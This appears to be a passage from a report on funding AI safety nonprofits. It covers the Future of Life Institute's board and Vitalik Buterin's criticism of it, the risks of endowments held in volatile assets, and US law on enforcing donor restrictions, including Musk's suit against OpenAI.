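In 2022 the Lightcone Foundation had four voting board members. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the Institute's president, was also president of the foundation. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, was secretary. Mihaela Chita-Tegmark was treasurer, and the foundation disclosed a family relationship between her and Max Tegmark. The fourth member was Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

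The foundation counted one of its four directors as independent. Under IRS rules, a director generally does not count as independent if the charity or a related organization pays them as an officer or employee. The Institute paid Tegmark $466,421 that year, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827, so the independent director was presumably Tallinn. The foundation reported that it had a conflict-of-interest policy and had identified no conflicts in 2022.

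All four also sat on the Institute's five-member board, alongside Viktoriya Krakovna. So when it gave the Lightcone Foundation $162.6 million, four of the Institute's five directors made up the Foundation's entire board. They could then decide how much to send back to the Institute.

The arrangement appears largely unchanged in more recent records. The Institute's 2024 return lists the same five directors. Its 2025 audit lists its executive director as a board member of seven other nonprofits, including the Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora names Tegmark as the Lightcone Foundation's leader, and Cause IQ lists Aguirre as president of the Future of Life Foundation and Chita-Tegmark as its treasurer.

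The gift also changed what the directors earned. In 2021 Tegmark worked about 15 hours a week for the Institute without pay, and Aguirre received $62,118 for similar hours. By 2022 both worked nearly full-time. In 2025 the Institute paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and another $333,185 in consulting fees. Full-time executives of an organization with hundreds of millions of dollars would expect to be paid, and these sums are small compared with its spending. But the five people who now decide what these jobs pay include some who hold them.

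### Buterin's objection

Buterin opened his 2026 post by complaining that other people's posts kept mentioning his large donation and connecting him to the Institute's policy work. He wanted to set out where he agreed and where he did not. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, he said that the gift did not mean he endorsed all the Institute's positions, and that giving money does not by itself entitle a donor to take part in an institution's decisions.

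His main criticism was that the Institute had gone through "an internal pivot" and now relied mainly on cultural and political action, which he considered quite different from the approach he had been shown. By his account, the Institute believed that artificial general intelligence was approaching fast and that the Institute had to move aggressively to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. He worried that large pools of money behind coordinated political campaigns easily lead to unintended results.

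His example was biosecurity, where he wrote that the Institute's main strategy was to build guardrails into AI models and into the machines that synthesize biological material, so that they refuse to make anything dangerous. He called this "very fragile" because users can get around a model's refusals with clever prompts or further training. He expected people who relied on guardrails to conclude next that governments should ban open-source AI, and then to support one trusted company in dominating all the others. He also pointed out that governments tend to exempt their own national security agencies from such rules, although those agencies can be a source of the danger. His claim that guardrails are fragile is sound, since anyone who can download a model can retrain it to drop its refusals. The later steps are predictions about politics, and an organization could support guardrails without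 supporting a ban on open-source AI or the dominance of one company.

The accounts partly support his claim of a pivot. The Institute spent $1.0 million on marketing and communications in 2023, $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025, which raised their share of spending on its own programs from 16 percent to 33 percent. In December 2026 the Institute's front page, under the slogan "Fighting for a human future", listed four recent projects, three of them labeled "Communications". But grants to other charities were still the largest item in 2025, and the affiliates have also paid for other parts of the roadmap. The Lightcone Foundation gave about $8 million to the Improve the News Foundation in 2023 and 2024, which fits the promise to help people find out the truth.

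Buterin was nonetheless "heartened" by the Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, which in his view united people across the American political spectrum and across America, Europe and China, and by its research on how to keep AI from concentrating power. He said he had raised his concerns with the Institute privately several times before going public.

The Future of Life Institute did not immediately answer CoinDesk's request for comment. On its website, it acknowledges that Buterin is by far its largest donor but denies that he has any part, even informally, in its decisions. Its own teams develop its policy positions, and the board checks that they fit the mission. The Institute makes one exception to its claim that donors have no influence, for Tallinn, a past donor who votes as one of five directors under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. It also turns down money from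 AI companies and credits the Buterin gift with helping to guarantee its independence.

Buterin could not stop the Institute's spending. He objected repeatedly, first in private and then publicly, but the Institute did not need his consent. It nearly tripled its spending in 2025 and was still campaigning nine months after his post. If he had been funding the Institute through yearly grants, his private complaints would have implied a possible cut, whether or not he meant them to. Dustin Moskovitz accepted that he had caused a chilling effect among grantees, and that effect did not depend on a threat either.

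The test was mild, however. Buterin had attached no terms, so he had no legal claim, and he does not appear to have wanted control. A donor who had hinted at a second gift of the same size, or who had organized other funders against the Institute, would have been harder to ignore. CryptoRelief, which received the other half of the SHIB gift, spent part of it on medical infrastructure in India and passed part to Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative. A recipient can therefore choose to send money from an irrevocable gift back to its donor's projects.

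A donor's displeasure is poor evidence of whether the Institute's work got better or worse. If Buterin is right and the campaigns end in a ban on open models and one dominant company, a funder able to withhold money might have prevented a serious mistake. If the Institute is right that AI companies will otherwise write their own rules, the same funder would have held back some of the few people with the money to oppose them. The accounts list what the Institute paid for, but judging the campaigns would require examining what they changed, such as whether a law passed that would otherwise have failed.

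Outsiders can follow much of this because the Institute publishes its audited accounts and its tax returns are public. They can see, for example, that it paid a director for consulting and that its marketing costs tripled in a year. But they have limited power to act on what they find. The auditors' job was to check that the figures were fair, and they concluded that they were. Even Buterin, who had a better claim to be heard than almost anyone else outside the organization, ended up making his case on X.

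## Gifts made in volatile assets

A gift can bring in considerably less cash than it was worth on the day it arrived, as the Future of Life Institute found when it sold its SHIB. This can happen with any gift made mostly in a single asset, such as one company's shares or one cryptocurrency. People who can give away $200 million usually made their money from one company or one token, so an organization like Northgate would probably receive its endowment mostly in one asset.

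### From headline value to cash

The headline value of a gift is the number of shares or coins multiplied by the latest price. That price comes from the most recent trade, which may have involved a tiny fraction of what the charity holds. To sell everything, the charity has to accept lower and lower prices.

On some cryptocurrency exchanges the effect is easy to calculate. Uniswap, where SHIB first traded, lets people trade against a pool of two currencies, and its basic formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds $50 million of a token and $50 million of ether, and Northgate has tokens with a headline value of $200 million. If Northgate sells them all at once, the pool ends up with five times as many tokens and a fifth as much ether. Northgate gets $40 million, a fifth of the headline value, and the token's price falls by 96 percent. No matter how many tokens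 it sold, Northgate could not get more than $50 million from that pool. Selling slowly raises more because new buyers have time to arrive.

The price can also fall before the charity sells anything. The Indian COVID fund's share of Buterin's gift had a headline value of $1.2 billion and included joke currencies besides SHIB. According to McGregor and colleagues, news of the donation cut the price of two of these, Akita Inu by 44 percent and Dogelon Mars by 57 percent. Some holders attacked Buterin online, and a member of the fund tweeted that it was looking for ways to use the money without harming small investors in SHIB. Although the fund had no donor to satisfy, it still faced holders who did not want it to sell.

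The same problem affects much larger holdings. *Report 2024* (2024), from the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the Ethereum network, counts $22.2 billion in the treasuries of Ethereum-related organizations. The Foundation warns that most of these organizations hold mainly their own tokens, so the amount they could spend immediately is far smaller. The total also includes tokens they do not yet fully own.

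A charity sometimes cannot sell donated shares right away. When a company lists on a stock exchange, its early shareholders usually agree not to sell for up to 180 days, and a charity that receives their shares normally has to agree to the same restriction. Transferring shares in a private company may require the company's approval.

Accounting rules hide some of these problems. In the United States, a charity generally has to value an asset that trades on an active market at the quoted price times the quantity, even if selling the whole holding would push the price down. Under a 2022 revision, it also cannot discount shares for a contractual lock-up. Northgate could therefore report a $200 million contribution of tokens that it could not sell for even half that, and record the shortfall the next year as an investment loss. It would look like a rich charity that had invested badly, although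 it never had $200 million to spend.

### What volatility costs a fund that holds on

Volatility is the standard deviation of an asset's yearly returns. It is about 15 percent for a broad portfolio of shares, 60 percent or more for many large cryptocurrencies, and over 100 percent for many small tokens.

A loss hurts a fund more than an equal gain helps it. If an asset gains 60 percent one year and loses 60 percent the next, its average return is zero, but $100 has become $64, a loss of 20 percent a year. The general approximation is

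*g* ≈ *μ* − *σ*²/2

where *g* is the long-run growth rate, *μ* is the average yearly return and *σ* is the volatility. It follows from the fact that compounding adds up the logarithms of returns, and ln(1 + *r*) is roughly *r* − *r*²/2. The last column below shows the average return a fund would need to pay out 4.5 percent a year and keep up with 3 percent inflation.

| Volatility | Lost growth, in percentage points a year | Average return needed |
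|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.1 | 8.6% |
| 60% | 18 | 25.5% |
| 100% | 50 | 57.5% |

Volatility leaves the average outcome unchanged, but a few very large gains pull that average far above the typical outcome. Suppose Northgate puts $200 million into an asset with an average return of 10 percent a year and 60 percent volatility, and spends nothing for ten years. In the standard model of prices, the average result is about $544 million, but the median is $90 million. Northgate has a two-in-three chance of ending with less than it started with and a one-in-six chance of beating the average.

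Holding less of the asset quickly reduces the growth lost to volatility, because that loss depends on the square of the volatility. If Northgate keeps a quarter of its fund in this asset and the rest in cash, and rebalances regularly, the fund's volatility is 15 percent and the lost growth falls from 18 points to about 1. The share that maximizes long-run growth is the asset's average return above cash divided by the square of its volatility (the Kelly criterion). For an asset that beats cash by 10 points a year with 60 percent volatility, that share is 28 percent of the fund. Under this rule, keeping the whole fund in the asset would make sense only if Northgate expected it to beat cash by at least 36 points a year.

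A smoothed spending rule does not protect the budget for long. Suppose Northgate has $222 million in one token and pays out 4.5 percent of the fund's three-year average value, or $10 million a year. Then the token's price falls by 80 percent and stays there.

| | Fund before payout | Three-year average | Budget | Share of fund spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 222 | 222 | 10.0 | 4.5% |
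| First year after | 44 | 163 | 7.3 | 16.5% |
| Second year | 37 | 101 | 4.6 | 12.3% |
| Third year | 33 | 38 | 1.7 | 5.3% |

By the third year the budget has fallen by 83 percent, slightly more than the price, because Northgate had to sell tokens near the bottom to pay for the first two years. If the token then recovered completely, the fund would be worth only $154 million.

### Selling at once or holding

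A charity that would not spend $200 million in cash on a token has little reason to keep $200 million of the token. Founders often hold on to their shares because selling would trigger a large tax bill, but US charities generally pay no tax on such gains, and private foundations pay only 1.39 percent. Northgate should not expect a higher return for taking the risk, because investors can avoid the risk of any one company by owning many and so don't need to be compensated for it. Northgate also pays its staff in dollars, whatever the token is worth.

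UPMIFA requires a charity to diversify its investments unless it reasonably decides that, because of special circumstances, the fund is better served without diversification. The charity must also decide within a reasonable time whether to keep or sell property it receives. Both rules apply to quasi-endowments, which the statute's spending limits do not cover.

The best reason to wait is a thin market, but the price may move while the charity sells. If it sells evenly over *T* years, the average price it gets has a standard deviation of about *σ*√(*T*/3). For a token with 100 percent annual volatility sold over three months, that is 29 percent. The risk may be worth taking if a quick sale would halve the price, but not for shares in a large listed company, which Northgate could sell within days at a cost of a fraction of a percent.

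Northgate has a single payroll to meet, so it can't count on another organization's gains to cover its losses. Some donors would argue that only the average outcome matters, because one huge winner could pay for many losses. This makes sense for a grantmaker spreading its money over a whole field, but it works badly if everyone's holdings fall together, and much of the money in AI safety comes from technology and cryptocurrency fortunes.

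A donor who knows the company well may also expect its shares to keep rising, and founders are sometimes right about this. Such a donor can keep some shares and give more later, whereas a charity that holds them makes its independence depend on the donor's forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the charity may have to ask the same donor for more money.

Northgate can also sell part of its holding and keep the rest. If it sold the whole $222 million holding at a 19 percent loss, like the Institute's in 2021, it would have $180 million, enough for $8.1 million a year indefinitely. If it sold only $30 million, or three years' budget, and the price of the rest then fell by 80 percent, it could keep all its staff for three years. After that it would have a $38 million fund paying $1.7 million a year. A reserve like this gives Northgate time to find new funders but does not replace the endowment.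 A board that wants to sell gradually would benefit from setting the schedule in advance, because waiting for a price to recover is tempting.

### Foundations that kept one company's shares

The Lilly Endowment, a private foundation in Indianapolis, is the strongest example in favor of holding donated stock. It began with gifts of stock from the family behind the drug company Eli Lilly, and its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says those gifts are still the basis of its finances. Bloomberg's *Lilly Endowment Hits $80 Billion, Topping Gates as Largest in US* (2025) reports that the Endowment's assets grew by about 29 percent in 2024 to $79.9 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's, because of the company's weight-loss and diabetes drugs. That growth required the Endowment to give away nearly $3.6 billion in 2025, up from $2.3 billion the year before.

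Regulatory filings collected in HoldingsIntel's *Position history for LILLY ENDOWMENT INC's holdings in Eli Lilly and Company* show that the Endowment has sold 26.7 million shares since early 2019, more than a fifth of its holding. Even so, the holding's value rose from about $15 billion to $104.2 billion by September 2026.

The shares gained $26 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Hedge Fund Alpha, another site that tracks such filings. In the next quarter they lost $14.6 billion, about four years of grants at the 2025 level. The Endowment could absorb this loss because it had far more than it needed to spend.

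The Lilly Endowment had to wait a long time for its gains. Eli Lilly's share price fell by more than half between 2000 and 2009, and a research organization endowed with Lilly shares in 2000 would probably have laid off much of its staff before the company's weight-loss drugs arrived. The Lilly Endowment is famous partly because the company did so well. Many charities received shares in companies that later went bankrupt, and those gifts attract less attention.

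The David and Lucile Packard Foundation in California held most of its money in shares of Hewlett-Packard, which David Packard co-founded, and of a Hewlett-Packard spin-off. When technology shares collapsed after 2000, the foundation lost more than half its assets and had to cut its grants and staff.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark lost about 35 percent of its wealth in 2025 but still increased its grants. Its holding company, Novo Holdings, controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic. Novo Holdings (2026) reported that its total assets fell from 1,060 billion Danish kroner to 694 billion (€93 billion) that year, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price fell. Its separate investment portfolio grew from 216 billion to 226 billion kroner, while the rest of its assets lost about 45 percent of their value.

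Part of that loss was only on paper, because the Foundation's articles forbid it to sell Novo Nordisk's unlisted A shares. Novo Holdings' *Annual Report 2025* nonetheless values them at the price of the listed B shares.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation still committed a record 11.8 billion kroner in grants and philanthropic investments, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It pays for them from dividends and investment returns, which over the past decade have come about equally from the Novo companies and from other investments. Dividends alone came to 15 billion kroner in 2025, although Novo Nordisk suspended the share buybacks that had also provided cash.

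The 11.8 billion was only 1.7 percent of the Foundation's year-end assets. To spend as cautiously, Northgate would need about $590 million to cover its $10 million budget. It would also need assets that pay dividends, and young technology companies and most cryptocurrencies don't pay them.

### The Ethereum Foundation's cuts

The Ethereum Foundation is closer to what a safety organization might look like, because it employs its own researchers and holds mostly one volatile asset. On June 23, 2026, it announced in *The EF's new structure* that 54 people, about 20 percent of its staff, were leaving. Vitalik Buterin, a board member, wrote that it would cut its budget by roughly 40 percent that year, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum Foundation Cuts Budget 40% in Sweeping Restructuring*.

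The Foundation's treasury was worth $970.2 million in October 2024, with 81 percent in crypto, nearly all of it ether. CoinDesk (2024) put the treasury's fall since March 2022 at 39 percent, while ether's price had dropped by only 22 percent. The price drop cannot explain the whole decline, and the obvious other cause is spending, which was $105.4 million in 2022 and $134.9 million in 2023.

In June 2025 the Ethereum Foundation adopted a new policy, which its then co-executive director, Wang (2025), set out in *Ethereum Foundation Treasury Policy*. The foundation would spend 15 percent of its treasury a year at first and lower that rate roughly evenly over five years to 5 percent, which Wang called common for organizations with endowments. It would also keep two and a half years of spending, or 37.5 percent of the treasury, in dollars and similar assets, and periodically calculate how much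 ether to sell over the next three months to keep that reserve on target.

The reserve makes a forced sale of ether less likely, but it does not stabilize the budget, which is a percentage of the treasury's current value. If ether fell by half while the reserve was at its target, the treasury and the budget would both fall by 31 percent.

The policy can be used to estimate how much of the 40 percent cut came from the fall in ether's price. Lowering the spending rate from 15 to 13 percent, the first of five equal steps, would cut the budget by 13 percent even if the treasury kept its value. Ether traded at around $2,600 when the policy came out and at about $2,132 in May 2026, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum's ETH Gains in Line with Market*. By the time of the layoffs in June, it had fallen about 20 percent in a month, probably to around $1,700. With the reserve at its target, the total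 cut would be 23 percent at the May price and 32 percent at the June price. On these assumptions, the falling price explains between a quarter and a half of the 40 percent, and the planned reduction explains about a third. The rest would have other causes, such as money already spent or a decision to move faster than planned.

The lower estimate of the price's effect is more plausible if the baseline is right, because the reorganization took months and ether's June slide came too late to shape most of it. The price would matter more if the Foundation had set its previous budget near ether's peak of almost $5,000 in August 2025, or if its reserve was still far below target.

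Most of the people involved describe the cuts as a choice. Buterin said they were a deliberate move away from historically high spending, and acknowledged that "there was much that is lost". The Foundation linked them to its treasury policy and said it wanted to do its work without too much disruption from short-term market movements. Kim (2026), an independent analyst, concluded in *What a small EF means for Ethereum* that the aim was to lower costs and make the money last longer. The Foundation's share of all ether fell from 0.26 percent in October 2024 to about 0.16 percent in May 2026. The Foundation presumably converted some of that ether to dollar reserves, but spending 15 percent of a treasury each year shrinks it even when prices hold steady.

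Other evidence suggests that the Foundation had less choice than this implies. In its 2025 policy, it described 2025 and 2026 as pivotal years that justified heavier spending, and it promised to increase support in downturns and moderate it in booms. Yet it made a 40 percent cut in 2026, after a steep fall in the price of ether. The fall was probably not the main cause, but it made a planned reduction larger and harder to postpone.

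The cuts also affect people outside the Foundation. Trent Van Epps, who had coordinated some of its funding for developers, warned that the teams maintaining Ethereum could face a funding crisis within three to nine months. He estimated that sustaining them costs about $30 million a year, according to The Defiant's *Tom Lee Says 'Zero Chance' of Ethereum Funding Crisis*. Tom Lee, who chairs the largest corporate holder of ether, dismissed the warning, though his company has a lot to lose if investors believe Van Epps.

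*A Roadmap for Funding Ethereum's Open Source Infrastructure*, a proposal written when ether was below $2,000, describes how such fears could reinforce themselves. If people expect Ethereum to run short of money, they think it less likely to succeed and value ether less, which leaves even less money for the work. Grants from the Lilly Endowment have no such effect on Eli Lilly's share price. A safety organization that held shares in an AI company could be closer to the Ethereum Foundation's position, because its own warnings might lower the value of its fund. It would also have a conflict of interest.

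## Donor intent and the changing of restricted gifts

After Northgate sells its donated shares, any written limit on the use of the gift applies to the cash. The donor has no claim on the money, even if it grows, but Northgate is still legally bound by the limit. Vitalik Buterin set no conditions on his gift, so he gave up that protection. Donors who set conditions cannot always enforce them in court, and the charity can ask a judge to change them.

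### Who can go to court

A state's attorney general can sue a charity that misuses a restricted gift. Charitable gifts benefit the public or a large, changing group, such as future patients, and no single member has enough at stake to sue. States differ on whether the donor can sue too.

In the late 1980s the Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport in Connecticut $250,000 for scholarships in medical-related education. The university spent the grants on nursing students, then closed its nursing school in June 1991. The foundation learned of the closure five months later. It sued, alleging that the university had mixed the scholarship fund with its general money and spent it. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport*, the Connecticut Supreme Court held in 1997 that the foundation had no standing (the right to bring the case), so the court never considered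 whether the university had misspent the money.

The court relied on the common law, the rules that judges have built case by case. Under the traditional rule, a donor can enforce the terms of a completed gift only if the donor expressly reserved a right to do so or kept some interest in the property, such as a right to take it back. The foundation replied that a state statute let a charity drop a restriction with the donor's written consent. That consent would mean little if the donor could do nothing when a charity didn't ask for it.

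A lower appeals court had found this persuasive, but the Supreme Court's majority did not. The statute was based on a 1972 model law, the predecessor of UPMIFA, whose drafters had written that the donor "has no right to enforce the restriction". Donors can deduct a gift only if they have given up control over it, and the drafters worried that a right to sue might look like control.

A New York court reached the opposite result four years later. In 1971 R. Brinkley Smithers, a recovered alcoholic, promised St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment center, on condition that he approve the detailed plans and staff appointments. By 1978 he thought the hospital had broken the agreement, and he stopped paying after giving a little over half of the money. The hospital's president spent two years winning him back. In 1983 Smithers gave the rest as an endowment, listing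 the permitted uses in a letter that the president signed.

Smithers died in 1994. The next year the hospital announced that it would sell the center's building and move the patients into a hospital ward. His widow, Adele, demanded to see the accounts, and the hospital admitted that it had been moving money from the endowment into its general fund, calling the transfers loans. The attorney general made it return nearly $5 million but then agreed to a sale that would put only $1 million of the proceeds into the restricted fund. Adele Smithers sued on behalf of her husband's estate. While her appeal was pending, a newly elected attorney general negotiated a deal under which all the net proceeds of a $15 million sale would go to the restricted purposes.

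In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), the majority held that the donor's estate and the attorney general could both sue. His widow's accountants had found that the hospital had diverted money from his gift, and the attorney general learned from her court papers that it had also closed its detoxification unit. Justice Friedman dissented, arguing that limiting standing protects charities from vexatious lawsuits and that a court should not have to examine each plaintiff's motives. He also pointed out that Smithers had agreed to a sale of the building in 1981.

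The $14 million difference between the two settlements is good evidence that a determined donor can achieve more than an attorney general would alone, although the election also helped. But Friedman's worry had some basis, since Adele Smithers still objected to the improved settlement, apparently in part because it let the hospital treat addictions other than alcoholism.

Donors who win this kind of case do not usually get their money back. In an older New York case that both sides in the Smithers appeal discussed, alumni sued a seminary over a professorship they had endowed. The state's highest court let them sue and ordered the seminary to follow the terms of the gift, but would not return the fund to them.

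Heirs who sue for themselves have a weaker claim than an estate. A descendant of John Sterling's family sued Yale over its plans for the divinity school buildings that Sterling's money had paid for. In *Russell v. Yale University* (1999), a Connecticut appeals court applied the common-law rule that had defeated the Herzog Foundation.

The rule is more favorable to donors who create a charitable trust instead of giving to a nonprofit corporation. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted, lets the person who created the trust (the settlor) sue to enforce it, but does not expressly give heirs the same right. Under the code, a term that would return the money to private hands overrides a court's power to redirect the fund only if the money goes back to a living settlor or the trust is less than 21 years old.

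Most AI safety nonprofits are corporations, so a donor to Northgate who wants to be able to sue should reserve that right in the gift letter. Even the Connecticut court accepted that donors can do this.

### How a charity can change the terms

Courts use two doctrines to change a donor's terms. Cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", lets a court redirect a gift to a similar purpose when the original one has failed. Equitable deviation lets a court change how a charity runs the gift, such as where it operates or what it invests in, to serve the original purpose better. Deviation is easier to get, so lawyers often argue over whether a term is part of the gift's purpose or only a means to it.

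For a court to apply cy pres, the charity traditionally had to show that the purpose had become illegal, impossible or impracticable, and that the donor had a general wish to do good beyond the particular project. The Uniform Trust Code presumes the general wish and adds a further ground, that the purpose has become wasteful. UPMIFA applies similar tests to gifts held by nonprofit corporations. According to the law firm MSK, California has enacted them as section 18506 of its Probate Code. Section 6 of the model act gives Northgate four ways to change a restriction:

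1. **Ask the donor.** If the donor agrees in a written or electronic record, Northgate can drop or alter the restriction without going to court. The money must still serve one of Northgate's charitable purposes, and the donor cannot use the occasion to send it somewhere else.
2. **Ask a court to change a term about management or investment.** The court may do so if the term has become impracticable or wasteful, if it impairs the management of the fund, or if a change would further the fund's purposes in circumstances the donor did not foresee. The change should follow the donor's probable intention as far as practicable.
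3. **Ask a court to change the purpose.** The court may do so only if the purpose or the restriction on use has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. The new use must be consistent with the charitable purposes in the gift's written terms. The court can also order Northgate to pay the fund to another charity.
4. **Change it without a court.** This is for a fund worth less than $25,000 that is more than twenty years old. One of the four grounds for changing a purpose must apply, and Northgate has to notify the attorney general and wait 60 days.

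In both court procedures, the charity must notify the attorney general of its application, and the attorney general has a right to be heard. The charity does not have to tell the donor, although NCCUSL's comments recommend it. A donor who has reserved no rights could therefore learn about the change only after the judge has approved it, much as the Herzog Foundation learned about the nursing school.

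A few states give donors and charities more room to plan for changes to a gift's restrictions. Michigan's version of NCCUSL's act lets a donor consent in advance, in the gift's terms, to later changes. The West Virginia Legislature's *Release or modification of restrictions on management, investment, or purpose* goes further by allowing the terms to give the charity itself the power to change a restriction without following the other procedures.

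### The Buck Trust, the Barnes Foundation and Princeton

The hardest restrictions to change are those that can still be carried out but no longer look like the best use of the money. Beryl Buck of Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco, died in 1975 and left a trust for the needy and other charitable purposes in the county. The trust held mostly shares in a small oil company and was worth about $10 million. Shell bought the company in 1979, and the trust received more than $250 million for its shares.

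The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, thought it made little sense to spend so much in one rich county when poorer ones nearby needed it more. In 1984 it asked a court to let it spend part of the income elsewhere in the Bay Area, arguing that Buck could not have foreseen the increase in the trust's value and would have wanted a wider reach. The attorney general opposed the request, and in 1986 the judge refused it. The judge reasoned that the purpose was neither impossible nor impracticable because Marin still had charitable needs, and that the chance to do more good elsewhere was not a ground for cy pres. The foundation gave up the trust, and a new Marin foundation took over.

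The "wasteful" ground in the newer statutes probably would not reverse that result. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of trust law that judges often consult, applies it to funds much larger than their purpose can use. A judge who believed Marin could use $400 million might rule the same way today, even if other counties could use the money better.

The trust had to spend its money in Marin County, but the benefits could reach people elsewhere. Some of the income went to create what is now the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, which is in Marin but makes discoveries that people anywhere can use.

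The Barnes Foundation persuaded a court to change a much more specific instruction. Albert Barnes hung his collection of Renoirs, Cézannes and Matisses in a gallery in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. His trust document required that after his death, in 1951, the pictures stay exactly where he had placed them. He left an endowment of about $10 million but restricted it mostly to bonds, and inflation eroded it. Lawsuits in the 1990s used up much of the rest. In 2002 the foundation asked to move the collection into the city.

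Three large foundations, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, offered to help raise $150 million, but only if the collection moved and the board grew from five members to fifteen. In December 2004 Judge Stanley Ott allowed the move as a deviation. He decided that the location was a means of carrying out Barnes's purpose of art education, and that the foundation could not survive in Merion. Earlier in the case, he had complained that the attorney general's office was acting as an assistant to the foundation's lawyers. Former students and neighbors tried to reopen the case, but the judge held that they had no standing. The new gallery opened in 2012, with the pictures in their old arrangement.

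Barnes set some of the strictest terms of any American donor, and his endowment was supposed to keep outsiders from interfering. When the endowment ran down, the foundations that could replace the money were able to set their own terms. Strict terms protect a charity's mission only while the charity can afford to follow them.

In 1961 Charles and Marie Robertson gave $35 million in shares of A&P, a grocery chain, to the Robertson Foundation, a new supporting organization. It funded a graduate program at Princeton intended to prepare students for careers in government, especially in foreign affairs. Princeton appointed four of the foundation's seven trustees and the family appointed three. In 2002 members of the family sued, alleging that too few graduates went into government and that the university had spent more than $200 million on other things, which Princeton denied. By 2007 the fund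 was worth about $900 million.

The two sides settled in December 2008, shortly before the trial. Princeton took full control of the money and agreed to pay $50 million, plus interest, to a new foundation that the family would run for the same purpose, and $40 million toward the family's legal costs. The payments came to about a tenth of the fund's peak value. The Robertsons could sue without asking a judge to extend standing to heirs because some of them sat on the supporting organization's board. Princeton's legal bills were about as large as the family's, and $40 million would cover Northgate's budget for four years.

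### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, left its board in 2018, and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into it. Musk sued in August 2024, alleging that he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He argued that his gifts on these terms created a charitable trust, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had breached.

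Musk had no formal gift agreement listing those conditions and relied largely on emails. In September 2017 he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until its founders made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit, and Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In private notes that November, Brockman wrote that he "can't see us turning this into a for-profit without a very nasty fight". But when OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it did not tell the IRS of any agreement with Musk.

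In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she thought it was "a toss-up" whether a trust existed. Fortune (2025) reported that she was inclined to stop the restructuring if one did.

In January 2026 the judge in *Musk v. Altman* (2026) sent the case to trial, in an order that discusses the law in detail. OpenAI argued that donors cannot sue under California law. The judge disagreed, relying on earlier California cases and on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, which expressly allows a settlor to sue. The previous edition had expressly ruled out such suits.

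OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any interest in the money because most of it had reached OpenAI through donor-advised funds and a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money for a group that does not yet have its own tax exemption. The judge agreed that Musk no longer owned what he had paid into those accounts, but found that he could still sue OpenAI. She reasoned that his advisers had directed the payments and that nobody had found a case in which the intermediary refused. If other courts follow this ruling, a donor could give to Northgate through such an account, take the tax deduction at once and still enforce a restriction.

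The remaining question was whether the gift had terms to enforce. Under the Restatement, a gift for a charity's "general purposes" creates no trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, does. OpenAI argued that Musk had simply given money to support its mission. The judge ruled that a donor's specific purpose can overlap with what the charity already does, and left it to a jury to decide whether Musk had attached his two conditions.

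The jury never reached that question. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors unanimously found in less than two hours that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

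The time limits were three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal. Musk said he had not understood what OpenAI was doing until 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion. But Altman had sent him a draft of the for-profit's terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". To meet the three-year limit, he needed to show that he had no reason to discover the breach before August 2021.

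Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's finding about what someone knew and when.

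OpenAI won without proving that it had made no promises or had kept those it made. The judge's rulings on standing and donor-advised funds do not bind other judges, because they came from a trial court. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who did not need to prove that Musk had created a trust, had meanwhile negotiated conditions and let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. The restructuring left OpenAI's nonprofit with a large block of shares in the company.

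The verdict is a warning to donors who worry about slow change. An organization usually drifts from its mission in small steps, and a donor who objects to each step without suing may start the time limit for a lawsuit. But suing at the first sign of change looks vexatious, and the donor may have little harm to show.

### A gift for technical AI alignment research

Suppose a donor endows Northgate with $200 million "for technical AI alignment research", meaning work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. The phrase is specific enough to bind Northgate, for the same reason that "medical research" binds a hospital. Northgate could not use the income for advertising or lobbying. If Buterin had restricted his gift this way, the Future of Life Institute could not have spent it on the political campaigns he disliked, but it also could not have spent it on nuclear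 risk or news tools, which he had been glad to support.

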